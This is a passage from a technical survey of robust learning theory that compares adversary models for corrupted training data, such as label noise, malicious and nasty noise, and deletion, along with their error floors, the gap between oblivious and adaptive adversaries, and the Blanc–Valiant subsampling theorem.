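Min-max optimization can limit the effect of bad labels if the adversary may change only the labels' probabilities. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes this approach. It treats the prompts and responses as reliable because more data reduces the uncertainty about them, whereas human preferences remain noisy no matter how much data one collects.

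In a simplified version, the adversary can change the recorded probability of each preference by up to $r$. For a correctly labelled pair with a positive margin $m$, the worst case adds $rm$ to the loss, so increasing the margin eventually raises the loss. With $r=0.1$, the worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2. A mislabelled pair gets no extra weight, because its recorded probability is already 1. Whether min-max training amplifies corruption therefore depends on its ambiguity set. The sets that amplify it let the adversary move weight to the examples the model fits worst.

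### Reasons to study corrupted samples

Corrupted samples are of practical interest partly because few developers can inspect all their data. Zhai and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the photographs in CelebA and the comments in CivilComments may have been biased. Xu and colleagues add that thorough quality checks become too expensive when data come from many sources. If anyone can contribute data, for example by publishing a web page or rating a chatbot's answers, so can an attacker.

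Another reason is that the form of the errors is often unknown. Awasthi and colleagues list noisy labels, missing attributes, measurement errors and misspecified models alongside deliberate attacks. A learner could model each of these separately if the types present were known. A guarantee against an adversary who may change any 1% of the sample covers all of them, as long as together they affect at most 1% of the examples.

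Critics reply that this adversary models natural errors too pessimistically. Suppose each label in the running example flips at random with probability 20%. A hypothesis with a true error of $L$ then has an expected measured error of $0.2+0.6L$. The expected weighted errors of the uneven and even hypotheses become 29.6% and 26%, so weighted ERM still selects the even one on average. About 200 random flips therefore usually do less harm than seven chosen ones, although in a sample this small, chance will sometimes give the uneven hypothesis the lower measured error. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the COMPAS experiment also barely affected ERM.

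Ignoring too many examples can also reduce accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues varied the share of examples that DORO ignores on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at a share of 0.5% and fell when the share became too large. A learner that assumes far more corruption than there is will discard uncorrupted examples, which may come mostly from small groups.

The critics are right about random errors, but natural errors can also be systematic. If the annotators know group A well and group B poorly, their mistakes will be concentrated in B, where seven mistakes of the wrong kind are enough to change the learner's choice. The correction for random flips would not help, because it assumes the same error rate everywhere. Theorists have therefore also defined weaker adversaries, such as ones that can change only labels or only randomly selected examples.

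## Adversaries ranked by what they may change

The weakest adversary in this literature flips labels at random, and the strongest reads the whole sample and rewrites part of it. The others differ in who chooses the examples to corrupt and in what the adversary may do to them. In this section, $D$ is the clean distribution, $c$ is the true rule, and every clean example has the label $c(x)$. Unless stated otherwise, the learner's hypothesis class contains $c$, so ERM would reach an error near zero with enough clean data.

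### Changing labels

Under random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability $\eta<\frac12$. Massart noise lets the flip probability depend on the input, as long as it never exceeds $\eta$. This is more realistic because, as Diochnos notes, human experts find some items harder to label than others. Errors may cluster on certain inputs, but the correct label is more likely than the wrong one for every input.

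In malicious classification noise, each example is selected independently with probability $\eta$, and the adversary decides whether to flip the label of each selected example. Unlike in Massart noise, this decision may depend on earlier examples.

Under adversarial label noise, the adversary can flip any labels it chooses, up to a share $\eta$ of the total. It can therefore flip every label in a group that makes up less than $\eta$ of the population, leaving no correct labels for that group in the data. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, distinguishes two versions. In agnostic noise, the adversary chooses the corrupted labelling before the sample is drawn, and in nasty classification noise it sees the sample first. Blanc also notes that researchers measure error against either the corrupted labels or the clean ones. ERM gets within about $\eta$ of the corrupted labels,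 but predicting the clean ones is harder and more relevant here.

### Adding and replacing examples

An adversary with more power can also invent inputs. Under Huber contamination, the training distribution is

$$P = (1-\eta)D + \eta N,$$

where the adversary picks $N$ in advance. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe this adversary as oblivious to the clean points and able only to add outliers.

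In malicious noise, a coin toss again selects each example with probability $\eta$, but the adversary may replace the whole example with anything. It knows the examples so far but not the ones to come. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also defines a strong version, in which the adversary sees the entire sample and all the coin tosses before it acts. In both versions, the coin tosses don't depend on what the examples contain, so the adversary can't choose which examples to replace, and the unselected ones are still a random sample from $D$.

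An adversary that may move the distribution by up to $\eta$ in total variation distance can choose which part of the clean probability to remove, up to $\eta$ in total, and put the same amount elsewhere. It still acts before anyone draws the sample.

Strong contamination gives the adversary the same freedom after the sample is drawn. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this adversary to classification. In Blanc and colleagues' definition, the number of edits follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and success probability $\eta$, so the adversary can imitate a weaker one without being allowed extra edits.

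### Deleting examples

An adversary who can only delete removes a share $\eta$ of the clean distribution, and the learner receives samples from the rest. No false examples appear, so in classification the result is a covariate shift. In the running example, the original population is half A and half B. Deleting 89% of group B, which is 44% of the original population, leaves a mixture of 90% A and 10% B.

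For classification, we can bound the damage. Let $D'$ be the distribution that remains and $Q$ the part that the adversary deleted, so that $D=(1-\eta)D'+\eta Q$. A learner that works for every input distribution has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $D'$. At worst, it gets everything in $Q$ wrong, so

$$L_D(h)\le(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon+\eta.$$

Deletion can do far more harm when the task is to learn about the distribution itself. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which only one value has positive probability, say 1%, and that value is the mean. With clean data, the learner waits until some value occurs twice and reports it. An adversary with a budget of 1% can remove every copy of that value, and the remaining data carry no information about the mean.

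Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, found that this weakness separates deletion from addition in general. Their learner must output a distribution close to the true one in total variation distance. They start with a class of distributions too rich to learn from any finite sample, and give each distribution a rare extra value that identifies it. The new class is learnable because the learner can wait until the identifying value appears. Deleting those values makes the class unlearnable again.

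Adding false points, by contrast, never makes a learnable class unlearnable. The learner can run its original algorithm on every sufficiently large subset of the sample. At least one of these subsets contains no false points, and a standard selection procedure picks a good candidate from the results. With 10% Huber contamination, the learner's final distribution is within 20% plus $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that any class learnable under deletion remains learnable when the adversary may also add points.

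These results don't account for computing time, and trying every large subset takes exponentially long. They also don't carry over to binary classification, where a finite VC dimension is enough for learning with or without corruption. In that setting, deletion raises the error by at most the $\eta$ in the bound above.

### Which adversaries can be ranked

At the same rate $\eta$, many of these adversaries form a chain in which each can imitate the one before it. Random classification noise is Massart noise with a constant flip probability. Massart noise is a case of Huber contamination, because every clean example keeps at least $1-\eta$ of its original probability, and the remainder can serve as $N$. A malicious adversary can imitate Huber contamination by drawing each replacement from $N$. A strong contamination adversary can imitate malicious noise by choosing its targets with coin flips.

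Massart noise and adversarial label noise belong to a second branch. Adversarial label noise includes Massart noise and moves the labelled distribution by at most $\eta$ in total variation, so the total variation adversary can imitate its oblivious form. The total variation adversary can also imitate Huber contamination and deletion, and the strong contamination adversary can imitate the total variation adversary through the coupling described earlier.

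Some pairs have no weaker member:

- Adversarial label noise can eliminate every correct label for a rare input, which neither a Huber nor a malicious adversary can do. But it can't invent inputs, and they can.
- A malicious adversary can make later examples depend on earlier ones, whereas the total variation adversary always leaves the draws independent. The total variation adversary can remove the examples of its choice, and the malicious one can't.
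- An adversary who only deletes can't produce a wrong label, and the label-flipping adversaries can't make an input disappear.

The names of these models are inconsistent. Bahng and Zhang write in the 2026 MIT notes that strong contamination is "also known as Huber contamination". Diakonikolas and Kane use Huber's name for a much weaker adversary, who only adds points and cannot see the sample first, as do Ben-David and colleagues. A guarantee against "Huber contamination" may therefore be strong or weak, depending on the author. "Malicious" is ambiguous too, since malicious classification noise affects only labels and malicious noise affects whole examples. Nasty noise, despite its name, counts as poisoning under Diochnos's distinction between poisoning and noise.

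### How much error is unavoidable

For most of these adversaries, even unlimited data can't reduce the error to zero. The standard proof uses the method of induced distributions, which applies the reasoning about the two coins to classification. The theorist picks two possible true rules and gives the adversary a strategy for each, so that the corrupted data have the same distribution in both cases. If no hypothesis is good for both rules, the learner must do badly on at least one.

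Suppose the input reveals only a papaya's group. Both rules label group A as tasty, but one labels group B as tasty and the other labels it as bad. Let $p$ be the share of B in the clean population, which can take any value here. A deterministic hypothesis assigns one label to B, so its error is at least $p$ under one of the two rules. The adversary wants to make the rules indistinguishable for as large a $p$ as possible.

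A malicious adversary replaces each example it controls with a B example that has the wrong label. The learner then sees correctly labelled B examples with probability $(1-\eta)p$ and wrongly labelled ones with probability $\eta$. These are equal when

$$p=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, this gives $p=1/9$. Among 1,000 examples, the learner receives about 800 from A, 100 from B with the label "good" and 100 from B with the label "bad", whichever rule is true. The error floor is therefore 0.111. Diochnos gives the same argument in terms of the noise a learner can tolerate. For an error below $\varepsilon$, the rate of malicious noise must be below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For an error below 1%, this limit is slightly less than 1%.

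Under strong contamination, the adversary can instead flip half of B's labels, as in the earlier attack on the running example. With a budget of $\eta$, it can do this to a group of size

$$p=2\eta.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the group makes up 20% of the population. The adversary flips 100 of about 200 B labels, and the floor is 0.2. Blanc traces this argument to the paper by Bshouty and colleagues. The argument uses only label flips, which the adversary can choose before the sample exists, so adversarial label noise and total variation corruption have the same floor. An adversary who can only delete can hide a group of size $\eta$, which gives a floor of 0.1.

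ERM matches these lower bounds, up to sampling error. For strong contamination, this follows from the earlier $2\eta$ guarantee. Under malicious noise, the true rule disagrees with the sample only on corrupted examples, so it makes at most about $\eta n$ mistakes on the sample, and ERM's hypothesis makes no more. Even if all its mistakes fall on the $(1-\eta)n$ clean examples, its error is at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$.

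| Adversary | Who picks the examples | What may change | Error floor | At $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | A coin | Labels always flip | 0 | 0 |
| Massart noise | A coin whose bias depends on the input | Labels always flip | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | The adversary | Examples disappear | $\eta$ | 0.1 |
| Huber contamination | A coin | Whole examples, drawn from a fixed distribution | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 0.111 |
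| Malicious noise | A coin | Whole examples | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 0.111 |
| Adversarial label noise | The adversary | Labels | $2\eta$ | 0.2 |
| Total variation corruption | The adversary, before the draw | Whole examples | $2\eta$ | 0.2 |
| Strong contamination | The adversary, after the draw | Whole examples | $2\eta$ | 0.2 |

Being able to rewrite inputs doesn't raise the floor for an adversary who picks its own targets, because flipping labels already does the maximum damage. It does help an adversary whose targets are chosen at random. If that adversary can only flip labels, it reaches about 10% of the labels in each group, and correct labels remain the majority in every group. If it can also rewrite inputs, it can move all of its corrupted examples to B.

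### Randomised answers and rare inputs

These floors apply to hypotheses that always give the same answer to the same input. A randomised hypothesis can toss a coin for each papaya from B, so it is wrong on half of B under either rule. This halves the error in the examples above to 0.056 under malicious noise and 0.1 under strong contamination.

Blanc determined the best error that randomised hypotheses can achieve in general. It is half of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for malicious noise and $\eta$ for adversarial label noise. The algorithm for malicious noise needs a sample size proportional to the VC dimension and runs ERM about $1/\varepsilon$ times. It outputs a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven members of the original class.

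For strong contamination, the optimum is $\frac32\eta$ if the learner must work for every input distribution, and $\eta$ if it knows the input distribution. A large enough sample of clean, unlabelled inputs can replace a full description of the distribution. A learner facing a distribution shift often has such inputs too, so they can help against both threats.

The deterministic floors also depend on one input occurring many times, and real photographs or emails rarely repeat exactly. Blanc shows that when no single input is very likely, a learner can turn a randomised hypothesis into a deterministic one with about the same error by tossing the coin once for each input and keeping the result. For example, if every papaya in B could be told apart, the hypothesis could label a random half of them "good" and the rest "bad".

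ERM doesn't exploit this. Diochnos gives an example with strings of bits, where the true label depends only on the number of ones. No individual string is common, but every hypothesis in the class must give the same label to all strings in a layer, meaning all strings with the same number of ones. An adversary can pick several layers whose total probability is just above $\varepsilon$ and flip slightly more than half of the labels in each. ERM then mislabels every string in those layers, although the adversary flipped only a little more than $\varepsilon/2$ of all labels. A hypothesis outside the class that split each of those layers at random between the two labels would have about half the error. The $2\eta$ floor therefore limits every deterministic learner on common inputs, but on rare inputs it is partly a weakness of ERM.

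### Why ERM survives random label flips

When a coin flips the labels, ERM can get arbitrarily close to the true rule. A hypothesis with true error $L$ disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: it is wrong and the label is correct, or it is right and the label has flipped. The total probability is

$$L(1-\eta)+(1-L)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)L.$$

This increases with $L$ as long as $\eta<\frac12$, so on average the best hypothesis on clean data is also the best on noisy data, even if no hypothesis in the class is perfect. The noise only shrinks the differences between hypotheses by a factor of $1-2\eta$.

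Smaller differences take more data to detect. A hypothesis with true error of at least $\varepsilon$ has an expected disagreement rate at least $(1-2\eta)\varepsilon$ above that of the true rule. ERM avoids all such hypotheses if the sample measures every disagreement rate to within half of this gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

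$$n\ge\frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

For 1,000 hypotheses, 99% confidence and an error below 10%, about 6,800 examples are enough if 20% of labels flip, and about 61,000 if 40% do. The earlier bound for clean data requires about 115. The learner needs only an upper bound on $\eta$, and the lowest disagreement rate in the class gives an estimate of $\eta$.

An adversary gains nothing from being allowed to leave some of the selected labels unflipped. Diochnos presents Sloan's short proof. If every selected label in a sample has been flipped and the adversary restores one, the true rule makes one mistake fewer and any other hypothesis makes at most one fewer, so the true rule's lead can't shrink. The same sample size is therefore enough for malicious classification noise, of which Massart noise is a special case.

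The proof requires the true rule to be in the class. Suppose instead that the best hypothesis errs on 4% of examples and another errs on a different 8%. The coin selects 30% of all examples, and the adversary flips the labels of only those selected examples that the worse hypothesis gets wrong. The better hypothesis's measured error rises to 6.4% and the worse one's falls to 5.6%, so ERM picks the worse one. If the adversary had flipped every selected label, the measured errors would have been 31.6% and 33.2%, and ERM would have picked the better one. Fewer flips can therefore do more damage when every available hypothesis is imperfect, as in the running example.

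Label noise can also make learning computationally hard. Parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, are easy to learn from clean data. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn them under random label flips, and some cryptographic systems rely on this assumption. In other cases, only ERM is slow. Finding the AND of features that best fits a noisy sample is NP-hard, but another method learns these rules efficiently under random flips by using the whole sample to estimate which features to leave out.

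### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

Strong contamination is also called nasty noise. With unlimited computing time, the errors under nasty and malicious noise differ by at most about a factor of two. For efficient algorithms, whose running time is polynomial in the number of input bits, Blanc and colleagues found that whether the two are similar depends on if the learner must work for every input distribution or only for one fixed distribution.

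If it must work for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner with error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$ can be converted into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of at most

$$1.01\,\big((1-\eta)\,\varepsilon+\eta\big).$$

Apart from the factor 1.01, this is the bound for deletion, because the total variation adversary deletes a share $\eta$ of the clean distribution and then adds the same amount of its own. The malicious-noise learner already tolerates the additions. The deletions only change the input distribution, and the learner works for every input distribution. If the learner reaches the malicious-noise floor of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, the formula gives $2\eta$, the floor for nasty noise. Extending this from the total variation adversary to one who sees the sample requires a further result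 by Blanc and Valiant.

Because of the equivalence, older methods for malicious noise can also be used against nasty noise. For example, suppose a learner needs 1,000 clean examples and 0.7% of the data are malicious. About one in every thousand batches of that size is then entirely clean, so the learner can train on many batches and test the results. Before this work, nobody had shown that learners could in general tolerate a comparable rate of nasty noise.

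The conversion also needed a new way to make learners reliable. Normally, a learner that usually succeeds can become almost certain to succeed by training on several batches and choosing the hypothesis that does best on held-out data. A nasty adversary sees both the batches and the held-out data and can coordinate its edits across them. Blanc and colleagues show that the normal method can then fail, and they give another that works.

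The equivalence no longer holds when the input distribution is fixed. Suppose one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Then for any factor $r$, there is a class of rules over uniformly random bits that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\eta/r$. The existence of one-way functions is a standard assumption in cryptography, and arguably its weakest.

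In this construction, the labels of some inputs reveal the bits of a codeword, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of all other inputs look random to anyone without a key. The learner can compute this key from the codeword with a little guesswork, so learning the rule requires recovering the codeword from corrupted data.

A malicious adversary can add false examples for a bit, but it can't choose to remove the honest ones. The learner then sees examples that assign both values to the same bit. Since the true rule gives each bit only one value, the learner knows that the adversary has interfered with this bit and can treat it as missing, even though it can't tell which examples are false. The code lets the learner produce a short list of possible codewords even when many bits are missing, and the learner can use the remaining examples to identify the right one.

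A nasty adversary leaves no contradictions, because it replaces the honest examples. All codewords in the construction consist mostly of 0s, so the adversary needs only a small budget to change every 1 to a 0. The learner then sees a string of 0s whatever the secret was, and cannot tell that the adversary changed anything.

This is consistent with the equivalence for arbitrary distributions. If the input distribution never produced the inputs that reveal the codeword, no efficient algorithm could learn these rules even from clean data. The rules are learnable under malicious noise only because the fixed distribution guarantees that those inputs appear.

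Many learners ignore contradictory examples. Blanc and colleagues define this as giving the same output when someone adds an input twice, once with each label. ERM with a fixed rule for ties does this because every hypothesis gets exactly one of the two examples wrong. Learners that use only correlations between labels and functions of the input also do, since the two examples cancel out.

For such algorithms, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is at most a factor of two. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces an honest example with a false one. A malicious adversary can achieve the same effect by adding the false example and a copy of the honest one with the opposite label, which cancels the honest one. An efficient algorithm of this type that tolerates 10% malicious noise can therefore be converted into one that tolerates any rate of nasty noise below 5%, with almost the same error.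 If one-way functions exist, the factor of two cannot be improved.

So a large gap requires an algorithm that exploits contradictions, and the only known example is a class of rules built for the purpose. No one knows whether any naturally occurring class has this property.

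## Whether an adversary gains by seeing the sample

An oblivious adversary shifts the distribution that the training data are drawn from. An adaptive adversary edits the sample after it is drawn and, by the coupling argument, is at least as strong. But the error floor for classification is $2\eta$ against both, so any advantage from seeing the sample must be in something other than the floor, such as how many edits the adversary needs or how much data the learner needs.

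The running example shows a small advantage of the first kind. Seven well-chosen label flips in group B were enough to make weighted ERM select the uneven hypothesis. An adaptive adversary makes exactly seven. An oblivious adversary can relabel the same kind of example in the training distribution, but then the number of flipped labels among the 1,000 draws is random. If it relabels 0.7% of the distribution, it gets at least seven flips only 55% of the time. To get them 95% of the time, it has to relabel about 1.2%, or 12 examples on average. (This ignores chance variation in the clean examples, which an adaptive adversary could also exploit.)

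For other tasks the advantage is much larger, and for one it is unlimited.

### One cost function, two adversaries

To compare the two adversaries fairly, both must be able to make the same kinds of edits. Blanc and Valiant ensure this by giving both the same cost function $\rho(z,z')$ for turning example $z$ into $z'$. As before, the adaptive adversary may edit the sample as long as the average cost per example is at most 1. The oblivious adversary may replace the clean distribution $D$ with any $D'$ for which some coupling of $z\sim D$ and $z'\sim D'$ satisfies

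$$\mathbb E[\rho(z,z')]\le 1.$$

An adaptive adversary sees the sample, and its budget limits how much of that sample it can corrupt. An oblivious adversary has a budget for corrupting the distribution instead, so it must decide what to do with each possible example without knowing which others the learner will draw.

Most of the adversaries from the previous section fit this scheme:

| Permitted edit | Cost | Oblivious version | Adaptive version | Degree $d$ |
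|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a label (two classes) | $1/\eta$ | Agnostic noise | Nasty classification noise | 2 |
| Turn an example into a blank | $1/\eta$ | Deletion from the distribution | Deletion from the sample | 2 |
| Turn a blank into any example | 0 | Huber contamination | Adding points to the sample | Number of possible examples |
| Turn any example into any other | $1/\eta$ | Total variation corruption | Strong contamination | Number of possible examples |

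A blank is a placeholder that lets the framework describe deletion and addition as replacements. For deletion, the learner ignores the blanks. For addition, the clean distribution produces a blank with probability $\eta$, and the adversary fills the blanks for free. The degree $d$ is the largest number of values that any one example can have after the adversary has acted, including its original value. (For addition, the table ignores the blank itself.)

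Malicious noise falls between the two additive versions in strength, because its adversary sees only the examples drawn so far. If the two versions are equivalent, malicious noise is equivalent to both.

### Algorithms that only use averages

Blanc and colleagues asked in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* whether every algorithm that works against an oblivious adversary has a counterpart that works equally well against an adaptive one. One of their examples shows that the counterpart sometimes has to be a different algorithm.

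Suppose an algorithm receives 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and outputs 1 if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With $\eta$ at 5%, an oblivious adversary can change the probability of heads by five percentage points. The number of heads still has a standard deviation of about 50, so the algorithm still outputs 1 about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and make the algorithm output 1 every time by changing at most 50 tosses, a tenth of the 500 it is allowed to change.

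The algorithm can fix this by tossing the coin 100,000 times and counting the heads among 10,000 tosses that it picks at random. The adversary can now edit 5,000 tosses, but it doesn't know which ones the algorithm will count, so the output is again 1 about 1% of the time.

Many algorithms don't need this change. A statistical query algorithm queries averages, such as the share of examples that a hypothesis gets wrong, rather than individual examples. It must work even if each answer is off by up to a small tolerance. Blanc and colleagues proved that if such an algorithm works against the oblivious adversary, it also works against the adaptive one, provided the sample is large enough for the number of queries and the tolerance.

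To see why, let $f$ be the highest value of a single share that the adaptive adversary can produce from a given clean sample. Under the usual corruption models that keep the sample size fixed, changing one clean example changes $f$ by at most $1/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, $f$ then exceeds its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2t^2n}$. With 10,000 examples, $f$ exceeds its mean by more than two percentage points in at most about one sample in 3,000.

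The mean of $f$ is no higher than what the oblivious adversary can achieve. Suppose we draw a clean sample, let the adaptive adversary edit it, and then pick a point at random from the edited sample. The oblivious adversary could have chosen the distribution of that point. So the adaptive adversary gains at most the small random excess. The proof handles several queries by combining them into a single weighted average and applying the same argument.

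When Blanc and colleagues wrote the paper, every algorithm they knew to be provably robust to adversarial noise could be written in terms of statistical queries. But some tasks that can be solved efficiently have no efficient statistical query algorithm, and rewriting an algorithm in this form can be difficult.

For adversaries who only add points, the same paper proved the equivalence for all algorithms, using a random subsample as in the coin example. The result applies, for example, to the Lasso, a standard method for choosing the relevant features in a regression. Other researchers had found settings where a Lasso-based method usually selects the right features against an oblivious adversary but often fails when the adversary sees the data before adding points. The theorem implies that the method would succeed in those settings if run on a random subsample of a larger dataset.

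The proof works because the points available to an adversary do not depend on the clean sample. For any fixed set of added points, the chance that the clean sample combines with it unusually badly shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A small subsample is also rarely enough to distinguish the full set of added points from many copies of a few of them, so there are few enough sets for the proof to cover them all. This doesn't work for deletion, because there are about $2^m$ ways to delete half of $m$ examples, and the effect of each depends on the examples themselves.

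Blanc and colleagues conjectured that subsampling would nevertheless work for every kind of corruption. Their one general reason was that if some algorithm using $m$ examples can match the original algorithm's performance against an adaptive adversary, then subsampling from a sample of order $m^2$ examples can too.

### The subsampling theorem

Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture in a paper that they first posted in 2024 and revised in October 2026. Let $A$ be any algorithm that uses $n$ examples. The new algorithm has three steps:

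1. It requests a larger sample of $m$ examples, which the adaptive adversary may edit.
2. It picks $n$ of the edited examples uniformly at random, without replacement.
3. It runs $A$ on those $n$ examples.

Now take any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the learned hypothesis has an error above 10%. Consider the highest probability of a "yes" that the oblivious adversary can force when it attacks $A$, and the highest that the adaptive adversary can force when it attacks the new algorithm. Blanc and Valiant prove that these differ by at most $\varepsilon$ if

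$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples the original algorithm uses, $m$ is the number the new one requests, $d$ is the degree from the table, and $\varepsilon$ is a change in probability, not the learner's excess error. For example, if $A$ fails at most 1% of the time against the oblivious adversary, the new algorithm fails at most $1\%+\varepsilon$ of the time against the adaptive one.

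The theorem covers every algorithm and every cost function of finite degree. The new algorithm runs about as fast as the old one, apart from the time needed to handle the larger sample. Blanc and colleagues needed this theorem for their comparison of malicious and nasty noise.

The theorem shows that a sample size polynomial in $n$ is enough against an adaptive adversary, but that size is far too large to use directly. With $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an adversary who can only flip labels, the formula gives about $5\cdot10^{15}$ examples, ignoring the unknown constant. If the adversary can replace whole examples and each example takes 100 bits to describe, the figure is 10,000 times larger.

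Even a much smaller polynomial increase in sample size can be too large. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* describes a classification algorithm with near-optimal error on independent data. When an adversary sees $n$ clean points and adds another $n$, all correctly labelled, the algorithm's expected error can be as high as 1/4. If the adversary has to choose its points without seeing the clean ones, the error is again near-optimal. According to the paper, ERM already comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum against the adaptive adversary, so subsampling can't improve on it if it needs polynomially more data.

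### Why a random subsample works

The difficult part of the proof is to show that, after subsampling, the adaptive adversary can do no more than the oblivious one. The proof cannot simply match each adaptive strategy with one oblivious strategy that produces the same subsamples, because Blanc and Valiant show, using the example of a coin, that some adaptive strategies have no such match.

Suppose the coin is fair and the adversary may change half of the tosses. After seeing all $m$ tosses, an adaptive adversary can turn over every toss that shows the less common side, making the sample all heads or all tails with equal probability. A random subsample of two tosses is then two heads or two tails, each half the time. No oblivious adversary can produce this, because independent tosses of a coin that can land on either side sometimes give one head and one tail.

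An oblivious adversary can produce a sample that is all heads or all tails, each with probability 1/2, by choosing at random whether to make the coin always land heads or always land tails. Both choices are permitted, since each gives a coin at total variation distance 1/2 from a fair one. Choosing at random gives this adversary no extra power, because the learner's failure probability is then an average over fixed strategies, and one of them must do at least as much harm as the average.

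It is therefore enough to show that the subsample always looks like a random mixture of oblivious strategies. The proof divides the possible edited samples into cases. Within each case, the subsample must look like independent draws from a distribution that the oblivious adversary could have chosen.

Treating every possible edited sample as its own case makes independence easy to establish. Picking $n$ points from a fixed list of $m$ without replacement is almost the same as picking them independently, because independent picks would select the same point twice with probability at most about $n^2/(2m)$. But the list may not resemble a permitted distribution. If the clean distribution is uniform over a trillion values, an oblivious adversary with a small budget must leave it spread over most of them, while a list of a few thousand values covers only a tiny fraction.

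A single point drawn at random from the edited sample has a permitted distribution, by the same argument as for averages. But several points from that sample may depend on each other, like the two matching tosses.

Blanc and Valiant choose an intermediate division by means of the pinning lemma, a result from statistical physics and theoretical computer science. We reveal about $k$ random points of the edited sample and treat each possible set of revealed values as a case. In the coin example, a single revealed toss determines all the others, so no dependence remains. In general, the lemma implies that the subsample's average distance from independent draws is at most about

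$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{2k}},$$

plus a term that is small when $m$ is large. This is below $\varepsilon$ if $k$ is of order $n^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$.

Revealing points also makes the clean examples less typical of $D$. Roughly speaking, $k$ revealed points carry at most $k\ln d$ units of information about the clean sample. Spread over $m$ examples, this changes the distribution of a typical one by at most about $\sqrt{k\ln d/(2m)}$ in total variation, and the distribution of $n$ of them by at most $n$ times as much. To keep this below $\varepsilon$, we need

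$$m\approx\frac{n^2\,k\ln d}{\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

which is the sample size in the theorem.

### Estimating the size of a set

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant prove this with a distribution that is uniform on an unknown set of at most $K$ values. The task is to estimate the set's size to within a constant factor, and the adversary may delete half of the data.

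The learner can count repeated values to tell whether the set contains 100,000 or 1,000,000 values. Among 3,000 clean draws, we expect about 45 matching pairs in the first case and 4.5 in the second. An oblivious adversary who deletes half of the distribution can at most double these numbers and can't reduce them, because matches are more common when the same number of draws falls on fewer values. The learner can therefore tell the two cases apart even after the deletion.

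An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats. Suppose it sees 60,000 draws and must leave 30,000. If the set contains 100,000 values, about 45% of the draws share their value with another draw. The adversary can delete all of these and a few others, leaving 30,000 different values. The learner also receives 30,000 different values if the set is larger, and if the smaller set is a random subset of the larger one, the learner cannot tell from the data which set the draws came from.

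In general, the required sample grows from about $\sqrt K$ to about $K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The degree for deletion is 2, so a large domain can't cause the increase. The result also means that the theorem's $n^4$ can't be improved below roughly $n^2$.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the sample helps the adversary in a more standard statistical task. A tester receives points in $p$ dimensions from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. It must decide whether the mean is zero or some unknown vector of length at least $\alpha$. The oblivious adversary commits to its false points before the sample is drawn, although it may coordinate them.

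Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the tester needs

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt p}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{p\,\eta^2}{\alpha^4}\right\}$$

points against the adaptive adversary and

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt p}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{p\,\eta^3}{\alpha^4},\ \min\left\{\frac{p^{2/3}\eta^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\ \frac{p\,\eta}{\alpha^2}\right\}\right\}$$

against the oblivious one. With 10,000 dimensions and both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ near 0.01, this comes to about 100 million points against the adaptive adversary and one million against the oblivious one. The first number is the second raised to the power 4/3.

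The simplest test adds up all the points and measures the length of the sum. With ten million points in this example, a mean of length 0.01 adds about 10 billion to the squared length. If the true mean is zero, an adversary can try to imitate this increase with its 100,000 false points. It can make them look ordinary, so that the length of their sum does not exceed that of 100,000 honest points. The increase then depends on the angle between the false sum and the honest sum.

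An oblivious adversary has to choose the direction of the false sum before the honest points exist. Two unrelated directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a correlation of about 0.01, so the false points typically change the squared length by only 0.2 billion. An adaptive adversary can point the false sum in the same direction as the honest one, which increases the squared length by as much as 20 billion, twice as much as a real shift would.

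The full tester must also handle false points that cancel out a real shift or that look unusual as a group. Removing suspicious points after looking at all the data would make the remaining honest points depend on the false ones, and so lose the advantage of facing an oblivious adversary. Canonne and colleagues therefore split the sample in two, use one part to choose a rule for rejecting points, and apply it to the other part.

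The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so its advantage does not come solely from choosing which honest points to remove, as it does when it deletes repeats.

The gap disappears for closely related tasks. Estimating the mean to within $\alpha$ takes about $p/\alpha^2$ points against either adversary, which is also 100 million in this example. If the tester knew the direction of the possible shift, it could average the points' positions along that direction, and seeing the sample would then help the adversary little.

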